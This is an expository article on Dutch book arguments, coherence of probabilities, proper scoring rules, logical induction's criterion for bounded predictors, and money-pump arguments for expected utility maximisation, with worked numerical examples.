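# Inexploitability criteria for bounded predictors: Dutch books, weaker forms of coherence and logical induction

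## Beliefs as prices, and what it means to exploit them

An inexploitability criterion judges a set of probabilities by what a bettor could win from it. A person with certain degrees of belief, or a program that outputs probabilities, agrees to trade bets at prices set by those numbers. If some combination of trades makes money for the other side however events turn out, the numbers are inconsistent with one another, and this can be discovered before the events happen. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, in 1937, argued on these grounds that rational degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

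The classical standard suits an ideal reasoner who sees every logical consequence of every belief at once, which no person or computer can do. Someone who knows how to calculate the digits of π may not know whether the 87,653rd is odd or even, because finding out takes work, and the classical standard makes no allowance for that. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces the search for a weaker standard back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. It also presents the most fully developed proposal for a bounded predictor, meaning a predictor with limited computing resources. The classical and weaker standards share most of their vocabulary, which comes from betting and financial markets.

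### Shares, books and worlds

A predictor is any procedure that assigns numbers between 0 and 1 to statements. Each number can be read as a probability, which measures confidence, or as the price of a share in the statement. A share is a contract that pays 1 dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If a predictor assigns 0.6 to "it will rain tomorrow", the price reading commits it to buy or sell a "rain" share for 60 cents with anyone who wants to trade.

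A short calculation connects the two readings. Someone whose probability for rain is q, and who buys a share at price p, gains 1 − p with probability q and loses p with probability 1 − q. The expected gain is q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p, which simplifies to q − p. So this person expects to profit from buying if p is below q, from selling if p is above q, and from neither if they are equal. Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* therefore assumes that a believer's highest buying price equals the lowest selling price. This is an idealisation, because most real dealers sell for more than they would pay, and need can change the prices a person accepts. Hájek gives the example of a gambler who is a dollar short of the bus fare home and accepts poor odds for a chance of getting it. Betting prices are thus imperfect evidence of what people believe, but for a predictor we stipulate that prices match probabilities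 and that two dollars count for exactly twice as much as one.

A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares at the predictor's prices. The trader picks the statements, the amounts and the side of each bet, and the bets together make up a book. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a sale as the purchase of a negative number of shares, which lets one formula cover both. A world is an assignment of true or false to every statement under consideration. If a book holds x₁ shares of one statement at price p₁, x₂ shares of another at price p₂, and so on up to k statements, the trader's gain in world W is

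G(W) = x₁(W₁ − p₁) + x₂(W₂ − p₂) + … + xₖ(Wₖ − pₖ),

where each Wᵢ is 1 if the statement is true in W and 0 if it is false.

In one example from *Logical Induction*, a trader buys three shares of a statement φ at 40 cents each and sells two shares of a statement ψ at 30 cents each. The trader pays $1.20 and receives $0.60, so starts 60 cents down. This is an ordinary gamble, because the trader can gain or lose money depending on which statements are true. If both are true, the three shares bring in $3 and the two sold shares cost $2, so the trader finishes 40 cents ahead. The trader gains $2.40 if only φ is true, loses 60 cents if neither is true, and loses $2.60 if only ψ is true.

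A Dutch book is a book for which G(W) is above zero in every possible world. Two badly matched prices are enough to produce one. Suppose a predictor quotes 0.6 for both "rain" and "no rain". A trader sells the predictor one share of each and collects $1.20. Exactly one of the statements will be true, so the trader pays out $1 and keeps $0.20 whether or not it rains.

| | It rains | It stays dry |
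|---|---|---|
| Trader receives for the two shares | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Trader pays on the "rain" share | 1.00 | 0 |
| Trader pays on the "no rain" share | 0 | 1.00 |
| Trader keeps | 0.20 | 0.20 |

At prices of 0.4 and 0.4, the trader would instead buy both shares for 0.80 and collect 1. The trader can guarantee a profit by buying or selling both shares unless their prices sum to 1. This requires no opinion about the weather, only the knowledge that logic rules out two of the four ways to assign truth values to the statements, those in which both are true or both are false. De Finetti called prices that admit no Dutch book "coherent". By the Dutch book theorem and its converse, prices are coherent exactly when they match the probabilities given by some distribution over the possible worlds.

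Economists use the wider term arbitrage for any riskless profit from inconsistent prices, such as one currency trading at different rates in two markets. A Dutch book is the case in which one price-setter supplies all the prices. The origin of the name is obscure. Hájek mentions the reputation of seventeenth-century Dutch merchants and actuaries for canny dealing, but thinks this etymology is speculative. The phrase was in print by 1955. He also warns that the word "bookie" can confuse newcomers to the literature. Philosophers usually use it for the clever party who picks the bets, but at a racetrack the bookie posts the odds, which is the predictor's role here.

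### Being wrong and being exploitable

A predictor that prices "rain" at 1 and "no rain" at 0 is as wrong as possible if the day stays dry. Its prices are still coherent, because they match a probability distribution that puts all its weight on rain. A trader who sells it a "rain" share for 1 dollar makes a dollar if the day is dry but nothing if it rains, so the sale is not a Dutch book. Hájek observes that even a bettor who knows how every bet will turn out can take money only in the circumstances that actually occur. That bettor profits from better information, and the same bets would break even or lose if things went differently.

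Coherence therefore concerns how prices fit one another, while accuracy concerns how they fit the facts, and an imperfect predictor can do well on one and badly on the other. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, with lower scores better. Suppose that on a dry day one predictor quotes 0.9 for "rain" and 0.1 for "no rain", while a second quotes 0.1 and 0.92. The first predictor's prices are coherent but score 0.81 on each statement. The second's prices sum to 1.02, so a trader can take 2 cents from it whatever the weather, yet its Brier scores are only 0.01 and 0.0064. A perfectly accurate predictor is also coherent, because pricing every truth at 1 and every falsehood at 0 matches the probability distribution concentrated on the actual world.

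A trader can also profit from repeated bets that are not Dutch books. Suppose it rains on one day in ten, but a predictor keeps quoting 0.9 for rain. A trader who sells it a share each morning that pays $1 if it rains will make an average profit of 80 cents a day. No single sale is a Dutch book, and an extremely wet decade would ruin the trader. Criteria differ on whether this trader has exploited the predictor or has merely been better informed.

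### Predictors and agents

A predictor only quotes prices, while an agent has preferences among outcomes and chooses between actions. A trader may be able to exploit those preferences even when no probabilities are involved. In a money pump, for example, the agent accepts each trade in a sequence that is certain to leave it worse off.

Much of the criticism of Dutch book arguments is that an agent with incoherent beliefs may still avoid a loss, by refusing to bet, by anticipating the bookie's strategy, or by never meeting a bookie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, some defenders have replied with a forced betting situation, in which someone has to post odds and an opponent then chooses the side and size of each bet. The entry questions how much this can establish, because a person who must post odds on a statement known to be either a logical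 truth or a logical falsehood might do better to post 0 or 1 and hope to be right, even if the evidence supports something in between.

A predictor is by definition forced to bet, so it cannot refuse. This simplifies the analysis, but it means that "exploitable" describes a set of numbers and does not predict that anyone will go bankrupt. Inexploitability also does not determine how anyone should act. Garrabrant and colleagues say that theirs is not a decision-making algorithm; it does not even choose which questions to spend its time on.

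### The choices behind a criterion

An inexploitability criterion must specify which traders count, which bets they may combine, when the bets settle, and how large or how certain the gain must be. The classical standard makes the strictest choice on all four, and every weaker criterion relaxes at least one. The classical standard admits every conceivable trader and every finite combination of bets, values the bets immediately against the whole truth, and counts any certain gain, however small.

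Prices fail the classical standard if any Dutch book against them exists. The bettor need not be cunning or even know the prices; a "bumbling idiot", in Hájek's phrase, could place the bets by accident. Ignoring the bettor's ability matters little when rain and no rain are both priced at 0.6, since anyone can see that the prices add up to more than 1. But in mathematics, only one answer about the 87,653rd digit of π is logically possible, so a trader who happens to know it has a sure win against any predictor whose price for "that digit is odd" lies strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this result by counting only efficient traders, whose computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

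In the rain example, neither sale guaranteed a profit alone. The trader was sure of 20 cents only after adding the two together, which assumes what philosophers call the package principle, that a collection of bets is worth the sum of what its members are worth. The principle can fail when placing one bet affects the outcome of another. Hájek describes a man who is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but whose wife hates his betting on politics. Betting on Labour can make him less likely to win a bet on her mood. Dutch book arguments against a predictor therefore need a setting in which trades don't affect the outcomes.

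A package of infinitely many bets can be disastrous even when each bet is worth taking. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne imagined Eve before an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. Each piece is worth eating, and she can eat any finite number without penalty, but eating infinitely many will get her expelled from the Garden. They concluded that a perfectly rational person may accept each of infinitely many bets and still refuse the whole package. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that coherent prices are safe from Dutch books, but they allowed only finite books, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Weaker criteria restrict the trader further, for instance by capping the size of a book or by letting the predictor sell at a higher price than it buys.

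A bet on an unproven conjecture may stay open forever, unlike a bet on rain, which settles within a day. The classical standard ignores this delay. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's holdings each day in every world that the theorems proven so far have not ruled out, so a trader can profit from shares that never pay. In their example, neither φ nor ψ can be proven, but it can be proven that at least one is true. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in all. Until this is proven, a world in which both are false remains possible, and the trader might lose all 5 dollars. Afterwards, the shares are worth at least 10 dollars in every remaining world, a gain of at least 5.

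The trader may also place the bets at different times. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, works through three wagers, the last of which must be placed after the other two. In one outcome the victim gains 8 cents and 50 cents on the early wagers and loses 60 cents on the late one, for a net loss of 2 cents. The net loss is the same in every other outcome. Philosophers call this a diachronic Dutch book. It exploits a difference between a person's earlier and later prices, and some philosophers doubt that such a change of mind is a fault.

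If "rain" and "no rain" are both priced at 0.501, a trader gains a fifth of a cent by selling one share of each. With no limit on volume, the trader can sell a million such pairs and keep 2,000 dollars. A criterion that allows small losses must therefore either measure them relative to the amount at stake or cap the stakes.

Certainty is harder to define, because "sure" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the statement that nothing is both red and green all over. A bet against it loses in every possible circumstance, though formal logic alone doesn't make it true. If "sure" meant only "foreseeable", a predictor could put a positive price on a mathematical falsehood without being at fault until someone refuted it. That definition is closer to what a bounded predictor needs.

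Because the classical standard requires a certain loss, it also permits some prices that a trader can bet against without risk. For example, it permits a price of 1 for a "rain" share, although a trader who sells at that price cannot lose and may win. In 1955 Abner Shimony proposed a stricter rule that forbids such one-sided bets, now known as semi-Dutch books. Under his rule, a predictor may give probability 1 only to what its evidence entails. Logical induction drops the demand for certainty, but a trader exploits the market only if its possible losses have a fixed limit and its possible winnings have none. If a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader who buys one share a day exploits it, because the trader risks only a finite sum before the proof appears and gains 50 cents a day forever after. A single gain of 20 cents from an inconsistent weather forecast would not count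 as exploitation.

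## Why avoiding a sure loss requires probabilities

A predictor whose prices break the laws of probability loses money to some finite book in every possible world. This is the Dutch book theorem of Ramsey and de Finetti. By its converse, a predictor whose prices obey those laws never faces such a book. The usual version of both results concerns a finite set of statements closed under "not" and "or", so that a set containing A and B also contains "not A" and "A or B". On such a set, the laws of probability come down to three axioms:

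1. No statement has a probability below 0.
2. A tautology, meaning a statement true by its logical form alone (such as "it will rain or it won't"), has probability 1.
3. If A and B cannot both be true, the probability of "A or B" is the probability of A plus the probability of B. This is the additivity axiom.

### The books that punish a violation

A trader can exploit a violation of either of the first two axioms with a single bet. As Hájek explains, a predictor that prices a share at −n pays a trader n to take something that cannot be worth less than nothing. Our predictors quote only numbers between 0 and 1, so they cannot make this mistake, but they can price a tautology below 1. If the price is 0.9, the trader buys a share, collects a dollar and makes a profit of 10 cents.

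A trader needs three bets to guarantee a profit from prices that violate additivity. Suppose a predictor prices "the red party wins" at 0.40, "the blue party wins" at 0.35 and "red or blue wins" at 0.65. At most one party can win, so the third price should be the sum of the first two, 0.75. The trader buys the share in "red or blue wins", which is underpriced, and sells the other two.

| | Red wins | Blue wins | Neither wins |
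|---|---|---|---|
| Trader receives for the "red" and "blue" shares | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Trader pays for the "red or blue" share | −0.65 | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| Trader collects on the "red or blue" share | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Trader pays out on the shares sold | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Trader keeps | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The payouts cancel in every column, leaving only the difference in the initial prices. In general, let the prices of A, B and "A or B" be a, b and r. If r is below a + b, the trader wins a + b − r with this book. If r is above a + b, the trader reverses all three trades and wins r − (a + b). Preventing a sure win from these three shares therefore requires r = a + b.

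De Finetti used the same method for conditional probability, the probability of one statement given that another is true. He considered a share that pays 1 if A and B are both true, pays 0 if only B is true, and is refunded if B is false. Let c be the price of this conditional share, a the price of a share in "A and B", and b the price of a share in B. A trader can copy the conditional share by buying one share of "A and B" and selling c shares of B. The net gains from the copy and the original differ by cb − a in every world, so the trader can make a sure profit by buying the cheaper of the two and selling the more expensive one. The only price that prevents this is c = a/b, which is the textbook formula for conditional probability.

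The converse theorem is that prices matching a probability distribution are not open to a Dutch book. If every set of prices were open to one, a predictor would have no reason to prefer coherent prices. Hájek compares this to the fact that everyone who breaks a given rule will eventually die, which is no reason to keep the rule, because everyone who keeps it will die too. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* indicates the method of proof, which is to consider expectations. Suppose the prices match a distribution that gives each world W a probability P(W). The average of Wᵢ over the worlds, weighted by P(W), is then pᵢ, so the weighted average of xᵢ(Wᵢ − pᵢ) is zero for every statement and every holding. The trader's average gain on the whole book is therefore also zero. A weighted average of positive numbers cannot be zero, so the book makes no profit in at least one world.

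### The geometric proof

A predictor may price only a few statements and not the combinations of them that appear in the axioms. A second proof covers any finite list of statements and also produces the winning book. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) credits this approach to de Finetti.

A list of k prices is a point p in k-dimensional space. A world is also a point, with a 1 for each true statement and a 0 for each false one. The convex hull of the worlds is the set of all their weighted averages, where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. These weights are a probability distribution over the worlds, so a point lies in the hull exactly when its prices are coherent.

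For "rain" and "no rain", the possible worlds are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the hull is the line segment between them, where the two prices sum to 1. The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off this segment. For "heavy rain" and "rain", the possible worlds are (0, 0) when it stays dry, (0, 1) in light rain and (1, 1) in heavy rain. The hull is the triangle with these corners, which contains every pair of prices in which the price of heavy rain is no higher than the price of rain.

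Now take any point p outside the hull and let p* be the nearest point inside it. Write u·v for the sum of the products of matching entries in two lists, and |u|² for u·u, the squared length of u. The trader's gain from a book x is then G(W) = x·(W − p). The winning book is the arrow from the quoted prices to the nearest coherent ones,

x = p* − p.

To see why it wins, start at p* and move a small fraction t of the way towards some world W. The new point is still in the hull, so it cannot be closer to p than p* is. Its squared distance from p is

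|p* − p|² + 2t(p* − p)·(W − p*) + t²|W − p*|².

If the middle term were negative, a small enough t would make this less than |p* − p|², which is impossible. So (p* − p)·(W − p*) is at least zero. Splitting W − p into (W − p*) + (p* − p) then gives

G(W) = (p* − p)·(W − p*) + |p* − p|² ≥ |p* − p|².

The trader therefore gains at least the squared distance between the quoted prices and the coherent set, whichever world is actual.

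A flat boundary separates the prices from all the worlds. The boundary is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and in general a hyperplane, the set of points y for which x·y equals some constant, where x lists the trader's holdings. For prices of 0.6 and 0.6, the nearest coherent point is (0.5, 0.5), so x = (−0.1, −0.1). The trader sells a tenth of a share of each statement and keeps 2 cents. Selling one full share of each makes ten times as much, which is the 20-cent profit.

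*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* applies the same proof with worlds replaced by the sets of objective chances that might be correct, such as the possible biases of a coin. A person whose probabilities lie outside the hull of those chances will pay more for some book than its expected value, whichever chances are correct. This person loses on average, though not necessarily on any single occasion.

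### The counterpart in finance

Financial economists rely on a close relative of this result, the first fundamental theorem of asset pricing. Under this theorem, a market with finitely many possible outcomes has no arbitrage opportunities exactly when some probability distribution gives every outcome a positive probability and makes each asset's price equal to its expected payoff, discounted for interest. Economists call this a risk-neutral distribution. A share in a statement is an asset that pays 1 or 0, so if we ignore interest, the theorem gives almost the same condition as de Finetti's. Both proofs separate a point from a convex set.

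The difference arises because the economists' definition of arbitrage includes the semi-Dutch books that Shimony's stricter rule forbids. To rule these out, the distribution must give every possible outcome a positive probability. Prices of 1 for "rain" and 0 for "no rain" therefore pass de Finetti's test but fail the economists' test.

The risk-neutral probabilities need not match anyone's beliefs. If investors will pay extra for assets that do well in a recession, market prices will imply a higher probability of recession than the investors believe, even if the prices allow no arbitrage. The theorem establishes only that the prices are consistent with one another, so any conclusion about beliefs requires a further assumption connecting prices to beliefs.

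### Incoherent prices are less accurate in every world

De Finetti also found an argument for coherence that involves no trading. The sum of the Brier scores of the predictor's prices is the squared distance |W − p|² from the prices p to the actual world W. If p is incoherent, moving the prices to the nearest coherent point p* reduces this distance whichever world is actual.

For prices of 0.6 and 0.6, the total score is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52 whether it rains or stays dry. For 0.5 and 0.5, the total is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in both cases. The predictor could therefore have known before seeing the weather that the second pair would score 0.02 better.

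This improvement depends directly on the trader's profit. Expanding the squares gives

|W − p|² − |W − p*|² = 2G(W) − |p* − p|²,

where G(W) is the gain from the book x = p* − p. The gain is always at least |p* − p|², so the improvement is too. An example from Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, has a forecast of 0.95 for one event and 0.55 for another that must occur whenever the first does. If the events are heavy rain and rain, the nearest coherent prices are 0.75 and 0.75. The book sells a fifth of a "heavy rain" share and buys a fifth of a "rain" share.

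| | Heavy rain | Light rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total Brier score at 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.205 | 1.105 | 1.205 |
| Total Brier score at 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 1.125 |
| Improvement | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Trader's gain | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce developed this line of thought into an argument that rational beliefs must be probabilities. He assumed that beliefs should be as close to the truth as possible, and argued that for any incoherent set of beliefs, another set is closer however the world turns out. Unlike the betting argument, this one applies even to someone who doesn't care about money.

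Predd and colleagues proved the same result for every continuous proper scoring rule, not only the Brier score. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score only by announcing the probabilities they hold. In their example, someone who believes an event has probability 0.6 expects a Brier score of 0.24 from announcing 0.6 and a worse score, 0.2425, from announcing 0.65. Under any continuous proper rule, every incoherent forecast scores worse in every world than some coherent forecast. No different forecast does at least as well as a coherent one in every world. If one did, its expected score by the coherent forecast's probabilities would be at least as good, which a proper rule excludes.

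The proof follows the geometric one but replaces the squared distance with a generalised distance. It assumes that the total penalty is the sum of separate scores for each event, an assumption that *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) considerably weakens. In *Dominating countably many forecasts*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014) proved that, for a large class of proper rules, an infinite collection of forecasts avoids a sure loss if and only if no rival forecasts beat any finite group within it by a fixed margin in every case.

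The accuracy argument still depends on the choice of scoring rule. Suppose we score a forecast by the absolute difference between price and outcome instead of the squared difference. The prices 0.6 and 0.6 then score 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 whether or not it rains. A coherent pair p and 1 − p scores 2(1 − p) if it rains and 2p if it doesn't. These two scores sum to 2, so they can't both be below 1, and no coherent forecast beats 0.6 and 0.6 in both worlds. The philosopher of science John Norton, in *Why Not Bayes*, objects that supporters of the accuracy argument assume their conclusion when they choose the rule.

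They can reply that the plain difference rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6 but only 0.47 for reporting 0.65. This is a good reason to reject the rule, but it doesn't fully answer Norton. The test for properness weights the two possible outcomes by p and 1 − p, so it already assumes that a forecaster's confidence in a statement and in its negation sum to 1.

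### Getting from prices to beliefs

Critics of Dutch book arguments generally accept the theorems but dispute the step from betting prices to rational belief. Additivity is the axiom most open to this objection. The Dutch book against someone who violates it has three bets, so it relies on the package principle, which says that someone willing to accept each bet alone should accept them all together. This principle can fail even when no bet affects the outcome of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus. He might stake 2 dollars on either of two wagers for a chance to buy a newspaper, but refuse to make both because he could lose his bus fare and have to walk home.

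Hájek points out that restricting the Dutch book theorem to bets that don't interfere with one another would make it false, since a person's only incoherent beliefs might concern exactly the statements where bets interfere. The objection from interference is serious for a theory of human rationality, but it has less force for a predictor, which has no other plans that betting could disrupt and which by stipulation trades any package of bets at the sum of the posted prices.

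People also don't value money linearly. Someone who thinks rain is as likely as not may pay at most 450 dollars for a ticket worth 1,000 if it rains, and the same for a ticket worth 1,000 if it doesn't. If we read these prices as degrees of belief, we get 0.45 for each outcome. These are incoherent because they sum to 0.9 rather than 1, even though the person's actual beliefs are coherent. De Finetti proposed keeping the stakes small, but Ramsey had already noticed that people may not bother with small bets.

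Another answer is to make the prizes units of utility, a measure of how much the person values an outcome. According to Hájek, this could make the Dutch book argument redundant. The usual way to define utility is to prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions acts as if maximising expected utility under some probability distribution. That proof is already an argument for probabilities.

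Hájek raised another difficulty, which he called the Czech book. If a trader can take 20 cents for certain from a predictor that prices "rain" and "no rain" at 0.6 each, then reversing both trades gives the predictor 20 cents for certain. Incoherent prices therefore create sure gains as well as sure losses, and it isn't obvious why only the losses should count.

Hájek's solution is to assume that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Someone with coherent prices of 0.5 and 0.5 will then sell both shares at 0.6 and make the same 20 cents. So coherent bettors can also make sure gains, but only incoherent ones accept sure losses. The problem is simpler for a predictor, because the trader chooses which side of each bet to take. Hájek's survey treats forced betting of this kind as a game in which one player posts the numbers and the opponent chooses the bets. The opponent can make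 the first player lose, even in the outcome that is best for that player, exactly when the numbers are incoherent.

### Norton's objections

Norton objects more broadly that the Dutch book argument assumes its conclusion. Requiring everyone to state a betting price for every statement already forces beliefs onto a single numerical scale. He sees no reason to measure belief by money, and imagines an enlightened Buddhist without material desires, who would be unable to believe anything if belief were measured that way.

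Norton also argues that some states of evidence don't fit the scale. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes will occur, and the evidence gives no more support to any of them than to its negation. A person who follows this evidence and accepts bets at even odds will stake 1 dollar on each outcome, win one bet, lose two and end up a dollar poorer. Norton blames the decision to bet for the loss and thinks the beliefs may be reasonable.

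His third argument concerns fair prices. If the same bet is made many times at price q, and the statement is true a fraction r of the time, the average gain on a one-dollar share is r − q for a buyer and q − r for a seller. Both sides do equally well only if q = r, and fractions of this kind automatically satisfy the probability axioms. Norton concludes that assuming fair prices exist amounts to assuming the axioms.

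This works only if "fair" means that buyers and sellers actually do equally well over many bets. The Dutch book theorem requires only that a predictor be willing to both buy and sell at its stated price. A predictor that quotes 0.6 for both "rain" and "no rain" meets this condition while violating the probability axioms.

A similar objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Brian Hedden, is harder to dismiss. The expected-gain formula that links confidence to price, q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p, weights the losing case by 1 − q. Suppose someone has confidence 0.6 in rain and also 0.6 in no rain, and weights each case by their confidence in it. Their expected gain from buying "rain" at price p is then 0.6(1 − p) − 0.6p, which is zero at p = 0.5. The same is true of "no rain". This person has incoherent beliefs but would trade at coherent prices, so a bettor could not exploit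 them with this pair of bets.

Norton says that the assumptions of the Dutch book argument roughly hold in casinos, insurance and futures markets, where every bet has a buyer and a seller and money is at stake. He denies only that they hold everywhere. His arguments thus weaken the claim that every rational believer must have probabilities, but the result still holds for a predictor whose numbers are prices by definition. However, such a predictor could quote separate prices for buying and selling, as the statistician Peter Walley proposed, and so avoid a Dutch book without having a single probability for each statement.

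### A sure loss as a sign of inconsistency

Many defenders of Dutch book arguments don't think the lost money is the real problem. Ramsey wrote that if someone's beliefs broke the laws of probability, "his choice would depend on the precise form" of the options on offer. The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt developed this into the view that a Dutch book is just a vivid way of showing an inconsistency. In the election example, a "red or blue" share pays the same in every world as one "red" share and one "blue" share together. The predictor values the first at 65 cents and the pair at 75, so it has given the same payoff two prices, which is a defect even if no trader ever notices.

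This reading answers the objections that someone could refuse to bet or could meet a generous bookie who offers only sure gains, because the inconsistency remains in both cases. But it still relies on the package principle, since anyone who rejects that principle can deny that the pair must be worth the sum of its parts.

The Dutch book argument also locates the fault in how a person values bets, which may not be a fault in what they believe. David Christensen imagined Thought Police who torture anyone with incoherent beliefs, which would make incoherence unwise but not a mistake about the world. In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, he tried to separate the argument from practical interests. He suggested that being more confident in P than in "P or Q" is the same sort of failing as believing P and disbelieving "P or Q". His later version considers simple agents who value only money and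 value it linearly. He argued that if their beliefs justify bets that together guarantee a loss, the beliefs themselves must be defective, and would be defective in anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the loss comes from the beliefs and the preferences together, so the beliefs alone may not be to blame. This objection doesn't help an incoherent predictor, because its beliefs and its valuations of bets are the same numbers.

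The inconsistency reading fits the second axiom less well. Someone who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved might price it at 0.9. A trader who buys a share is certain to gain 10 cents, but the book contains only one bet, and the person has set only one price for it. Hájek asks whether this person has contradicted themselves or merely lacks logical omniscience, which is knowing every logical consequence of one's beliefs.

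## Why avoiding a money pump is said to require utility maximisation

Philosophers and economists have applied the test of exploitation to an agent's preferences as well as to a predictor's prices. Many claim that an agent is safe from money pumps only if it acts as though it assigned a utility to every outcome and always chose the option with the highest expected utility. A theorem shows that satisfying four conditions on preferences is equivalent to maximising expected utility. Money pump arguments try to show that a trader can exploit anyone who violates these conditions. These arguments are still contested, although nobody disputes the theorem.

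### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern studied preferences among lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with one prize. An agent strictly prefers X to Y if it likes X at least as much as Y but not the other way round, and is indifferent if it likes each at least as much as the other. Write pX + (1 − p)Z for the lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, states the four axioms as follows:

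1. Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
2. Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Independence: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, then it strictly prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any p between 0 and 1.
4. Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of X and Z is worse than Y.

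By the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when the agent ranks all lotteries by their expected utility for some utility function u. A lottery's expected utility is the sum, over all outcomes o, of u(o) times the probability of o.

Suppose the best outcome is a car, the worst is nothing, and a bicycle lies in between. The axioms guarantee some probability, say 0.7, at which the agent is indifferent between a bicycle for certain and that chance of a car. The bicycle's utility is then 0.7, with the car at 1 and nothing at 0. The independence axiom lets us replace the bicycle with its equivalent inside any larger lottery, so an even chance of a bicycle or nothing is worth a 0.35 chance of a car. Every lottery reduces in this way to a chance of a car. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

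The theorem doesn't involve exploitation. Thornley complains that writers on AI safety have for years cited "coherence theorems" as showing that any agent that fails to maximise expected utility will pursue a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. He examined the theorems they cite and found that none of them shows this. The Dutch book theorem restricts only beliefs. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

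### Pumping money from cyclic preferences

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 who could be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. The academic prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in rank costs only $500, but prefers assistant to full because it pays $1,000 more. A dean who knows this offers to swap contracts for $20 each time. Starting as a full professor, the academic pays to become an assistant professor, then an associate professor, then a full professor again. The academic now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the offers.

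This money pump works only on someone who treats each offer as the last, an objection that *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* also raises. Suppose the academic knows that all three offers are coming. Accepting the second would lead to accepting the third, and the academic would end up a full professor, $60 poorer. Refusing the second means keeping the assistant post at a cost of $20, which the academic prefers. The academic therefore accepts only the first offer, paying $20 for a job they like better. Reasoning from the last choice back to the first is called backward induction.

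Gustafsson accepts the objection and redesigns the pump to work against people who look ahead. The dean now makes up to three offers and leaves as soon as the academic accepts one. In the first, the dean offers to leave if the academic pays $20. The other two are free swaps. The table is easiest to read from the bottom.

| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
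| First | Full professor, $20 poorer | Associate professor | Accept |
| Second | Associate professor | Assistant professor | Accept |
| Third | Assistant professor | Full professor | Accept |

The academic pays $20 to keep a contract they could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. Accepting any offer ends the dealings, so unlike some earlier money pumps, the argument doesn't depend on how the academic would behave after making a mistake.

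The academic could escape by deciding at the start to refuse every offer. But at the third offer, this plan means keeping the full professorship while preferring the assistant post. Gustafsson considers it irrational to act against one's own preference, and argues that anyone who changes the preference to keep the plan has conceded that the preference was at fault. He relies on a principle he calls decision-tree separability, by which the rationality of a choice depends only on what can still happen. He also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force a loss in even one possible situation, so it doesn't matter how rarely a dean makes such offers.

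Another objection is that a trader can pump even someone who prefers more money to less. The trader offers an infinite series of trades, each for a larger sum, so accepting one more always looks better than stopping. But anyone who accepts them all must return the money and pay a penalty. Gustafsson answers that rationality can't require accepting every offer, since a person who foresaw doing so would refuse the first. But wherever the person stops, they could have had more by stopping later. Gustafsson therefore treats paying for what one could have kept for free as a sign of irrationality, but not merely missing a gain.

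### Pumping money from violations of independence

Suppose someone prefers a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, because they don't want to risk getting nothing. They also prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since both are risky and the first has the bigger prize. Many people find these preferences reasonable, but they violate independence, because each option in the second pair is a two-in-three chance of getting the corresponding option in the first pair, and otherwise pays nothing.

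Gustafsson's pump against this pattern has two stages. The person holds a ticket with a two-in-three chance of becoming an even chance of $3 million; otherwise it becomes worthless. A trader offers to leave in return for a payment of, say, $100. If the person refuses and the ticket becomes an even chance of $3 million, the trader will offer to exchange it for a certain $1 million.

The person can foresee accepting that exchange, so refusing to pay $100 now amounts to holding a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The person prefers the original ticket to that chance, even after paying $100, and so pays. Refusing both offers would have left the person with the same ticket and an extra $100, whatever happened in the draws.

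This scheme depends on foresight, which protected the academic from the dean's first scheme. Someone who considered only the present offer would see no reason to pay $100 for a ticket they already held. The argument also requires decision-tree separability, because a person who could commit to refusing the later exchange would have no reason to pay.

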